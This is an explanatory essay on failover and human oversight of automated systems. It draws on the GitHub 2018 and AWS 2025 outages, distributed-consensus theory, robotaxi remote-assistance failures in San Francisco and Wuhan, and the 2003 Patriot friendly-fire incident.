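GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. At 22:52 UTC on October 21, 2018, routine maintenance on optical equipment cut the connection between its US East Coast network hub and its main data centre, also on the East Coast. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), the connection was back after 43 seconds.

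Orchestrator, the program that manages GitHub's databases, runs at several sites. By then its copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast, which could still reach each other, had formed a majority and begun promoting databases on the West Coast. When the connection returned, GitHub's applications immediately started sending writes to those databases.

The old primaries in the East held several seconds of writes that had never reached the West, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. The West soon held writes that the East lacked, so neither side had a complete history. Engineers could have reversed the promotion with almost no harm before the first new write in the West, but afterwards they couldn't switch back without losing data or reconciling the two histories.

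Staying in the West didn't work well either, because many applications were still in the East and their database calls now had to cross the continent. If a round trip takes 60 milliseconds and a page makes 30 calls one after another (both figures are invented), the page takes 1.8 seconds longer to load.

The engineers decided to protect the data and accept a longer outage. They paused some services, restored several terabytes of backups in the East, and let the restored databases catch up with the West. All the primaries were back in the East by 11:12 the next morning, but clearing the backlog took until 23:03. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break, although many parts of the site worked throughout. GitHub lost no user data, but its staff were still reconciling some writes by hand when the company published its analysis.

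An expiry rule caused another problem during the recovery. Over five million automatic notifications to other services had piled up, and about 200,000 were older than an internal time limit. The software dropped these before engineers noticed and raised the limit. The engineers had set the limit for normal operation, when notifications that old would have been rare.

### What no design can guarantee

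In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service can't guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once, a claim now known as CAP. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. Consistency here means that the whole service behaves like a single machine that handles one request at a time, so a read always returns the latest write. Availability means that every working machine eventually answers every request. Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even when the network loses messages.

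For the proof, suppose the machines are split into two groups and the network loses every message between them. A customer changes a stored value from 0 to 1 in the first group, which has to confirm the write because the service is available. Another customer then reads the value from the second group, which also has to answer. The second group hasn't received the write, so it returns 0, which is out of date. To avoid this, the service would have to refuse either the write or the read.

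A service faces this choice only while messages are being lost. Gilbert and Lynch show that if machines have timers and messages have a known maximum delay, a service can give correct answers whenever messages get through and risk stale ones only when they don't. A machine sends a request and waits up to twice the maximum delay plus the processing time for a reply. If messages take at most 50 milliseconds, processing takes 10, and no reply has arrived after 110 milliseconds, a message was lost. Most real networks don't guarantee a maximum delay, so engineers must choose a timeout that will sometimes be wrong.

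Without a maximum delay, machines can't be sure of agreeing on even a single yes or no. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this result, known as FLP, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), for machines that have no synchronised clocks and can't detect a crash. If just one machine may stop without warning, every agreement procedure can run forever without reaching a decision. In the proof, the network eventually delivers every message, so the difficulty comes entirely from being unable to tell a crashed machine from a slow one.

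The proof first shows that at least one set of starting votes leaves the outcome open. If the votes always settled the outcome, some set would lead to "yes" and another to "no", and changing one machine's vote at a time would turn the first set into the second. At some point, changing a single machine's vote would flip the outcome. But if that machine crashed before sending anything, the others couldn't know how it had voted, so they would have to reach the same decision either way, which is a contradiction. The proof then shows that from any open position, delaying messages in the right way leads to another open position. If the delays keep falling that way, the machines never decide.

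Fischer and colleagues stress that people can still solve such problems in practice by making more realistic assumptions about timing. Engineers commonly design agreement software so that bad timing may postpone a decision but can't produce two conflicting ones. The software therefore waits by default during a long silence, which leaves some customers without service.

### Majorities, leases and numbered tokens

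The usual way to prevent two primaries is to require a majority, or quorum. If a network fault splits five machines into groups of three and two, the three can elect a primary and accept writes, while the two must stop. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one machine, so the two sides can't both have a majority.

The two machines in the smaller group may be working perfectly, but their customers still can't make changes. If the network splits the five machines into groups of two, two and one, no group has a majority and all five stop. A sixth machine doesn't help, because a majority is then four and the group can still lose only two. If the machines are spread across only two data centres, losing the one with the majority stops everything, and if they are split evenly, losing either one does. Engineers therefore often add a third site, although writes may then have to wait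 for a distant machine to confirm them.

A lease is a permission that expires. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases to keep copies of files consistent, and found that short ones limit the effect of failures and still perform well. *Can We Rely On Timers For Distributed Algorithms?*, on emptysqua.re, describes how databases can also use leases for primaries. A primary starts a timer and asks the other machines to start timers of the same length. A majority promises not to elect another primary until the time is up.

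This is safe only if the primary's timer runs out first, and clocks don't all run at the same speed. For example, if a lease lasts ten seconds and each clock may be 1% fast or slow (an exaggerated figure), then after 9.90 real seconds a fast clock on another machine reads ten seconds, while a slow clock on the primary reads only 9.80. The primary must therefore stop at 9.80 seconds by its own clock. A lease also delays recovery from a real crash, because the other machines must wait for it to run out before they elect a replacement.

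Even with good clocks, a primary may not detect that its lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that obtains a lease and then freezes while the system frees unused memory. The lease expires during the freeze, but the program resumes and makes an unsafe change. This used to happen in HBase, a database system. Checking the lease again before each write makes the error rarer, but the program can still freeze between the check and the write.

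It is more reliable to have the storage check each write. Each new lease comes with a higher number, called a fencing token, which the holder attaches to every write. In an example from the software company Hazelcast, client 1 receives token 1 and freezes until it loses its lock. Client 2 then receives token 2 and sends it to the storage. When client 1 resumes and sends its write, the storage rejects it because it has already received a higher number. etcd, an open-source project that makes coordination software for other programs, recommends the same check. The check works only if every system that accepts writes keeps track of the numbers. For example, a former primary could still send an e-mail through a server that doesn't check tokens.

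### AWS: an old plan over a newer one

During the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025, an outdated write got past a lock, a timestamp and a version check. AWS rents out computing services, including a database called DynamoDB. A customer's computer reaches DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical address of a machine that distributes requests.

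AWS updates these entries automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) explains that a program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run in separate zones and apply the plans. Craig Howard, an AWS engineer, said in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that the Enactors don't communicate with one another, because each link would be one more thing that could fail. He said they take turns using a lock, a DNS record that names the current holder and carries an expiry time.

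The outage then developed as follows, with plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force.
2. A repeatedly fails to get the lock and waits longer before trying again. Meanwhile, the Planner produces many newer plans.
3. Enactor B applies plan 145 and starts a clean-up that deletes very old plans.
4. A finally gets the lock for DynamoDB's main address in the region and writes plan 110 over the newer plan. It doesn't repeat its check.
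5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old. The address now leads nowhere.
6. Each later update must also save the current plan, so that operators can return to it. There is no current plan to save, so every update fails.

A's check was correct, but its result was out of date by the time A acted on it. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, customers and AWS's own services became unable to open new connections to DynamoDB in the region. Engineers restored the directory by hand at 2:25 a.m., and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the empty answers they had stored.

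Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the outage arose from five mechanisms meant to improve reliability: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved plan. After the outage, AWS built a mathematical model of the system and found that the original design was sound. Later software changes had introduced the fault, so a model made at the design stage would have missed it.

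Expired leases slowed the recovery. AWS manages its physical servers through leases that need a check-in every few minutes, and the check-in relied on DynamoDB. Virtual machines already running kept working, but by 2:25 a.m. many leases had expired, and AWS couldn't start new virtual machines on those servers. The management system then tried to renew all the expired leases at once. The queue was so long that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

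As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 servers need a lease and the system can handle 200 a second, the last server waits 500 seconds. If attempts time out after 300 seconds, 40,000 servers fail to get a lease and have to try again. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m. Further backlogs kept parts of the service impaired until 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the incident began.

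The DNS system had a good safe state, which was to leave the last working plan in place. AWS adds capacity weeks or months ahead, so most updates can wait for hours, though moving traffic out of a failing zone is more urgent. Engineers switched off the automation in every region within six hours of the start of the incident and had finished deploying the fix worldwide by October 28. If A had discarded its plan after being delayed for so long, the newer plan would have stayed in place.

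### Machines that give wrong answers

Majorities of this kind protect against machines that crash or lose contact. During the AWS outage, the Support Center moved to another region as designed, but a separate system that supplied account data was giving invalid answers. Engineers had designed the Support Center to bypass that system if requests to it failed, but the Support Center missed this fault, accepted the invalid answers and blocked legitimate customers.

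A machine may even send different answers to different partners. Theorists call this a Byzantine fault, or lying, though it needs no intent. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved that tolerating *f* such machines takes at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total, so three are not enough to tolerate one liar. If C tells A "1" and B "2", and B passes on the "2" to A, A knows that B or C is lying but can't tell which. With four machines, the three honest ones can exchange what they heard from C. They then all have the same three reports, and they get the same result if they apply the same rule.

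Silence helps to explain the number. If *f* of *n* machines may never answer, the others can't safely wait for more than *n* − *f* replies. The silent machines may be honest but slow, so up to *f* of those replies may be false. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if

(*n* − *f*) − *f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

Five machines can therefore tolerate two that crash but only one that sends false messages, and tolerating two of the latter takes seven machines. Pease and colleagues' procedure also needs *f* + 1 rounds of messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) restates the problem as one of generals who must agree on whether to attack, and shows that unforgeable signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 requirement. With signatures, a traitor can still lie about his own order but can't alter anyone else's. The generals also need a default for when no order arrives.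 The paper uses "retreat", but they can agree using any default that all the loyal generals share.

These bounds limit how many machines may fail together, but a common cause can make more than that number fail at once. At AWS, all three Enactors got stuck at step 6 because none could handle a missing plan. A majority vote among them would not have freed them, and voting among copies of one AI model has a similar weakness.

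### Which remedy would have changed each outage

| Remedy | GitHub, 2018 | AWS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a few minutes before promoting | Prevents the promotion, because the connection returns first | No effect, because the outage didn't begin with a failover |
| Require a majority for every write | Keeps the two histories compatible, but may slow every write | Lets two up-to-date Enactors outvote the delayed one, but they would have to communicate |
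| Leases | Stop the old primaries sooner, but may leave some writes stranded | Already part of the lock, which A held when it wrote |
| Numbered tokens | Don't recover writes already stranded in the East | Work only if the number belongs to the plan |

A majority of Orchestrator's copies agreed to promote GitHub's new primaries, but GitHub didn't need a majority to confirm a write. If it had waited for several sites to store each write before confirming it, the East couldn't have confirmed 954 writes that the West lacked. The databases would still have moved west and pages would still have been slow, but engineers could probably have moved the databases back without rebuilding them from backups.

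GitHub chose a simpler fix, which was to stop Orchestrator from promoting databases in another region. Under that rule, the break would probably have caused little more than 43 seconds of failed writes. But if a fire had destroyed the East Coast data centre, the site would have had to wait for a person to order the move to another region.

An ordinary fencing token would have failed at AWS because A obtained the lock after B had used it, so A's token would have been higher. A's plan number was lower, so the write should have depended on the plan number instead. AWS's lock already worked similarly, allowing an update only if the lock record was still in its expected state. Checking the plan number in the same step would have blocked plan 110 without the Enactors having to communicate. Repeating A's check just before the write would also have helped, but it would have left a short gap between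 the two.

### Should a person approve every failover?

Requiring approval for failover would lengthen ordinary outages, and GitHub's timeline gives a rough idea of the delay. Alarms began about two minutes after the break, and it took engineers about ten minutes to establish that the databases were in an unexpected arrangement. A hypothetical company with 12 database crashes a year, each resolved by automatic failover in 30 seconds, would have 6 minutes of downtime in total. Waiting ten minutes for approval each time would add two hours, which is more than the roughly 53 minutes a year that a promise of 99.99% availability allows.

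An outage like GitHub's once every ten years would average 145 minutes a year, so requiring approval for every failover would slightly reduce total disruption if it always prevented such outages. That difference is too small to rely on, especially as a minute of degraded service is usually less harmful than a minute without service. But if only one of the 12 failovers crosses regions, requiring approval for that one adds ten minutes of downtime a year and could prevent the same outage. This supports GitHub's decision to keep automatic failover within a region. The approver wouldn't have needed good judgement in 2018, because the connection was restored over nine minutes before anyone understood the problem.

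People are slower when many things fail together. At AWS, hundreds of alarms were firing, and it took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause, according to Howard's talk. Some of the repair tools also relied on the broken Enactor. The DNS problem was identified 50 minutes after the outage began. Approvers can also be wrong. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites classic studies in which operators' actions were a prominent cause of outages. Neither company compared approved failovers with automatic ones, so their accounts show how long people take but not whether they make better decisions than automatic systems.

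AI tools might shorten the diagnosis. AWS's engineers later used the company's assistant, Amazon Q, to analyse the logs. It helped them narrow the search, although the failure it identified occurred more than a minute after the outage began and was an effect, not the cause. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight limits. Neither of the last two had been tested in a controlled comparison in live operation that measured recovery and side effects.

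Limits on automatic failover can also reduce the harm without an approval step. Later in the AWS outage, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. The results alternated between healthy and unhealthy, so the failover system removed working capacity. Engineers switched automatic failover off at 9:36 a.m., which brought the capacity back and resolved the connection errors. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. But if the limit were 20% and half the machines really failed, the load balancer would keep sending requests to many of them until someone intervened.

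## Robotaxis that stop and wait for help

Unlike a database that stops accepting changes, a robotaxi (a taxi that drives itself with nobody at the wheel) becomes a physical obstacle when it stops in the road. Signals normally travel between the car and the company's staff in a fraction of a second, so the contact gap comes mainly from waiting for someone to be free. It grows when many cars need help at once.

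### What an unsure car can do

When a car's software is unsure, the car can continue on its own judgement, ask a person at a remote centre, or enter a minimal risk condition, the road-vehicle term for a safe state. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, several companies design their cars to enter this condition, typically by pulling over, if they can't reach a remote assistant in time.

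A moving car may have to act before its request for help is answered. If an answer takes ten seconds (an invented figure), a car travelling at 30 mph covers about 134 metres in that time. Unless the road ahead is clear, the car has to slow down or stop before the answer arrives.

The remote assistant usually doesn't drive the car. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as a project inside Google, describes its system in *Advice, not control* (2026). The car sends a specific question, an assistant answers it, and the software can use the advice or reject it. Assistants don't watch the cars continuously, so a car may get no human check when its software has high confidence in a wrong decision. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car at up to 10 mph.

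A car's ability to reject advice should protect against an assistant's mistakes, but it may not always do so. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said their software would ignore dangerous advice. However, the office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

It is also unclear what counts as a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, expects a level 4 system to reach one by itself, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the standard needs to set a minimum that a stop must meet, which implies that a stationary car isn't necessarily in a safe state. If a car waiting for help just pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, Smith would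 arguably class it as level 3.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and these arrived faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed the cars to park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

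Sources differ on whether the best-known figure from that day counts robotaxis or stoppages. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says in its account of a March 2026 hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at the hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The figure probably counts stoppages, because one car can stop several times and Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds.

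People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of them. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

While the cars waited for Waymo's staff, people trying to get them moved also had to wait to reach the company by phone. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

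### How the queue grows

Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how long each took, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue can grow. The company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026. If each request takes one minute, they can answer 70 a minute, so if 90 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait about 8.6 minutes (600/70).

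More generally, if requests arrive at a rate *a* and staff can answer them at a lower rate *s*, then after *t* minutes a new request must wait

(*a* − *s*) × *t* / *s*.

| Requests per minute | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Little or none | Short |
| 75 | 150 | 2.1 minutes |
| 90 | 600 | 8.6 minutes |
| 120 | 1,500 | 21.4 minutes |

The assistants can roughly keep up with up to 70 requests a minute. Above that, the wait grows for as long as the surge lasts, and a backlog remains afterwards. If requests arrive at 90 a minute for half an hour and then fall to 50, clearing the 600 still waiting takes another 30 minutes.

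The true request rate was probably lower than 90 a minute and the time per request longer. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, and all of them had happened within six hours, Waymo would have received only about 19 requests a minute, well within the capacity in the example. But a backlog did form, so either the requests were heavily bunched or Waymo's staff could answer far fewer than 70 a minute. If a request takes five minutes, 70 assistants can handle 14 a minute, and in practice some of them would be helping cars in other cities.

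Stalled cars can also cause new requests. In pictures from the blackout, Smith noticed some robotaxis blocking others. If one request in ten comes from a car that blocks another robotaxi, and the blocked car then asks for help too, 90 requests a minute become 100. The backlog then grows by 30 a minute instead of 20, so 11% more requests make it grow 50% faster.

### More staff, better order or an earlier stop

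In the example, 20 more assistants would stop the backlog from growing, though they would have little to do on most days. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Waymo has enough assistants. The company declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has per car, or when it would add capacity. About two weeks earlier, it had reported about 70 assistants and 3,000 cars worldwide, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars need help. If all 3,000 cars were driving and each needed one minute of help every 43 minutes, the 70 assistants would be busy all the time. If each car needed help once a day, the assistants would have plenty of spare time for a surge.

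Answering the most urgent requests first delays the others only slightly. If 5% of requests come from cars that are blocking an emergency vehicle, and assistants take these first, those cars get an answer almost at once. After half an hour, a new request from any other car waits 9.2 minutes instead of 8.6. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems. But it is hard to know which requests are urgent. A car at the front of a jam may have to move before the five behind it can, and Smith warns that this is hard to arrange if the system treats each car as independent.

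Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. The queue example supports this view. If the company stops all new requests after ten minutes, 200 are waiting and the staff can clear them in under three minutes. If it waits half an hour, clearing the queue takes three times as long. But a suspension can't end requests immediately, because cars may be carrying passengers and may have to cross more dark intersections before they can park.

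Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when stalled cars could block the roads that rescuers need most. Smith adds that if the power cut had also brought down all wireless networks, the cars couldn't have received any remote help.

The delays in Markey's report are instead latencies, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. One-way averages ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and Waymo gave 150 for its US staff and 250 for those overseas. This difference is one of the report's objections to overseas staff. An extra 100 milliseconds hardly matters for a car that has already stopped, since the 8.6-minute wait in the example is about 5,000 times as long. Latency matters more if the car is still moving, because the assistant may be looking at an outdated picture. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving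 dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that gives a similar limit for advice.

The office found that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and need a local driving licence but not a US one. No other company in the investigation used overseas assistants. The office argues that people who influence cars on US roads should have passed a US driving test. It asks whether the assistant in the school-bus case had a US licence but doesn't establish the answer, so that case can't show whether a licence would have helped.

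### Wuhan: a hundred cars and an unpublished cause

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Police recorded no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars.

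Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. The doors would open, but the passenger stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. Stopping there had not brought the passenger to a safe state, because staying in the car and getting out were both unsafe.

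The police blamed a suspected "system failure", without specifying what failed. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. A lost connection would explain why so many stopped together, and an automated message in the passenger's car mentioned a "network issue", but this is still an inference. In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not published the cause or details of its fixes.

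If Zhu is right, the two cities need different remedies. Waymo's cars could send requests, but too few people were free to answer them, so more staff or fewer requests would have helped. In Wuhan, extra staff could have done little over a broken connection. The cars would have needed to find a safer place to stop with only their own sensors and computers. Stopping when the connection is lost may make sense for a single car, but if a hundred cars follow the same rule and lose the same connection, they all stop at once, which is a common-cause failure.

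China's regulators reacted by suspending new permits for driverless vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports that companies couldn't add cars, start new test projects or expand to new cities, but Baidu's competitors kept their existing services running. Three government agencies met officials from the cities involved and told them to review their safety monitoring. The review ended in late June, and The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that some cities then resumed issuing permits. In August, Apollo Go resumed rides in a few outlying districts of Wuhan.

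In August 2026 China also announced its first mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, which covers remote assistance and takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to TechNode. The government's February draft, published before the Wuhan stoppage, would allow remote assistance in situations the system can't handle, such as collisions and malfunctions, and would require companies to monitor communications, according to the law firm Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). A Chinese technology column, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), reports that a later version, finished in June, requires a car to cope using its on-board system if the link becomes unstable or remote assistance fails. If the final text keeps this rule, the standard addresses what probably went wrong in Wuhan.

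Apollo Go's passenger risk notice, updated on August 18, lists network failures and lost communications among the known risks that passengers accept by ordering a ride. The notice may affect who is responsible for a stoppage, but it doesn't reduce the danger of stopping in a live traffic lane.

### When moving is the mistake

A robotaxi that tries to get out of the way, as the events in San Francisco and Wuhan suggest it should, can injure someone. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

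The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition. If it had waited for a person to check its cameras before moving again, that person might have realised where the injured woman was. Waiting for help caused trouble at San Francisco's dark intersections, but here it could have limited her injuries. Cruise later lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human driver, according to a California State Assembly document. Regulators also objected to how the company had informed them about the crash.

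Waymo's cars have made a similar mistake on freeways by entering places they should have avoided. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. In June it filed a recall describing more than a dozen such incursions, and it resumed the rides later in the year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

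On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones, despite corrective measures taken after May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries and calls the episodes largely isolated. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless paused freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance".

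The published accounts don't establish whether any of these cars requested help. If the cars didn't recognise the closure, it would not have triggered a request. In that case, more assistants would have made no difference, because Waymo's assistants respond only to requests.

### What "more decisive" software gains and risks

Waymo responded to the blackout mainly by making its cars request confirmation less often. The company says it introduced these requests out of caution early in its deployment and is now refining them to suit a larger fleet. Its cars now receive information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". At the hearing, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

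Suppose cars meet 7,000 dark signals and ask for confirmation at 10% of them, their own choice would be wrong in 1% of those 700 cases, and assistants catch 80% of the mistakes. The requests then prevent between five and six wrong crossings. If each request takes one minute, the cars spend less than 12 hours waiting. With the 8.6-minute wait from the earlier example, they spend about 100 hours waiting, mostly in the road. Applied to the whole fleet, the act-or-wait rule therefore favors these requests more on a normal day than during a surge.

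Waymo can reduce the requests by having its cars accept more doubt, but that would let the five or six mistakes through. It can also give the cars better information, which can remove the doubt. If the software detects no light, either the signal has failed or the cameras have missed a working one. Suppose one signal in 10,000 is normally dark, and the cameras miss a working signal equally often. A signal that appears dark is then really dark only about half the time, so asking makes sense. If a third of the city's signals are dark and the car has been told so, the chance that the signal is really dark rises to 99.98%. The car then has little reason to ask whether the signal works, though it still has to judge whether the other drivers will take turns.

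The outage notice can also become outdated. Once power returns, the chance falls back to one half, but a car that still has the notice would treat a red light it failed to detect as a four-way stop. Power may also come back in one district before another. The notice should therefore cover a small area and expire unless the company renews it, like a train's permission to run. A forged or mistaken notice would be worse, since every car that received it could make the same error. Waymo also needs a working link to send the notice. If the link fails, a car could count the dark signals it has passed and become more likely to treat the next one as broken, but the public descriptions of the update don't say whether Waymo's cars do this.

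The cars should have been more hesitant in the May and November freeway incidents, so making them more decisive would not fix that problem either. A slow, alternating crossing at a dark intersection gives other drivers time to react, while a mistake in a work zone can kill someone on foot. A single confidence threshold would therefore make the cars either too cautious at intersections or too bold near road workers.

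### Who sets the operating limits

A robotaxi's operating limits are called its operational design domain. In California, the manufacturer sets them out in its application and needs the DMV's approval to extend them to new areas. The California Public Utilities Commission approves the company's plan for protecting passengers.

Cities have much less influence. After the blackout, San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's expansion because stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the California Public Utilities Commission ruled that the protest was outside the scope of its review and that the DMV was responsible for whether the cars could drive safely. The DMV had already approved the larger area on November 21, 2025, a month before the blackout. The commission did ask Waymo to explain how it protects riders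 during major disruptions, and approved the expansion in August 2026.

San Francisco's officials objected that their emergency crews had to deal with stalled cars, and Waymo agreed that it relied on those crews too much. Smith argues that first responders in such cities are effectively subsidising the industry. A company saves money by employing fewer remote assistants, but its stopped cars then wait longer for help and can delay ambulance patients and bus passengers. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore hire too few assistants and let its cars wait too long.

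California's regulations announced in April 2026 shift some of this burden back to companies. They must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 53-minute wait was 106 times that limit. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised, which could eventually show how common such stoppages are. The DMV can limit how many cars a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. It can therefore bar a company from one kind of place, as it did with freeways, while the rest of the service keeps running.

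A limit on conditions is harder to apply than one on places, because conditions can change during a trip. If the rules put a citywide blackout outside a car's operating limits, hundreds of cars would have to stop driving within minutes of one another, and each would need somewhere to park. The new regulations raise a similar problem by letting local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, after which the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. Cars that can drive without help can obey, but a car stuck at a dark signal, 600th in the queue for an assistant, will still be there when the fire engine arrives.

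## Air defence and autonomous weapons cut off from command

A robotaxi that can't tell what to do can stop in the road, but an air-defence crew has no comparable option when a radar track looks like a missile flying straight at them. Holding fire may kill the crew if the track is a missile, and firing kills the people on board if it is a friendly aircraft. A US Army crew in Kuwait faced this choice in March 2003, with about a minute to decide and no direct line to headquarters.

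### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in Britain), the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. It was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet.

The crew of a Patriot battery, which fires surface-to-air missiles, were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards them. The battery challenged the track using Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal to which a device on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. When no reply came, the crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the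 Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

The software labelled the track as a missile, but the crew decided to launch. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the soldiers lacked their normal connection to headquarters, not that the system fired by itself. Taking the soldiers out of the process would hardly have helped, because the track met every criterion in the software. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame.

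The inquiry named eight contributory factors but did not sort them into uncertainty, coordination and integrity. Some could go under two of these headings.

| Factor | What the inquiry found | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-recognition criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so a descending Tornado could meet them | Uncertainty |
| Self-defence rules | They did not stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified | Uncertainty |
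| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to engage early and trust the system, with little training in spotting false alarms | Uncertainty |
| Operation without headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Coordination |
| IFF procedures | The battery had not loaded one of the sets of codes that coalition aircraft used | Coordination |
| Airspace control | The published procedures ignored where the Patriot batteries were | Coordination |
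| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | Coordination |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | Integrity |

The battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had proper voice and data links. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its IFF silent. The crew's own radar could not provide that picture. Headquarters might have, but the crew would have had to relay a question and receive the answer within the same minute.

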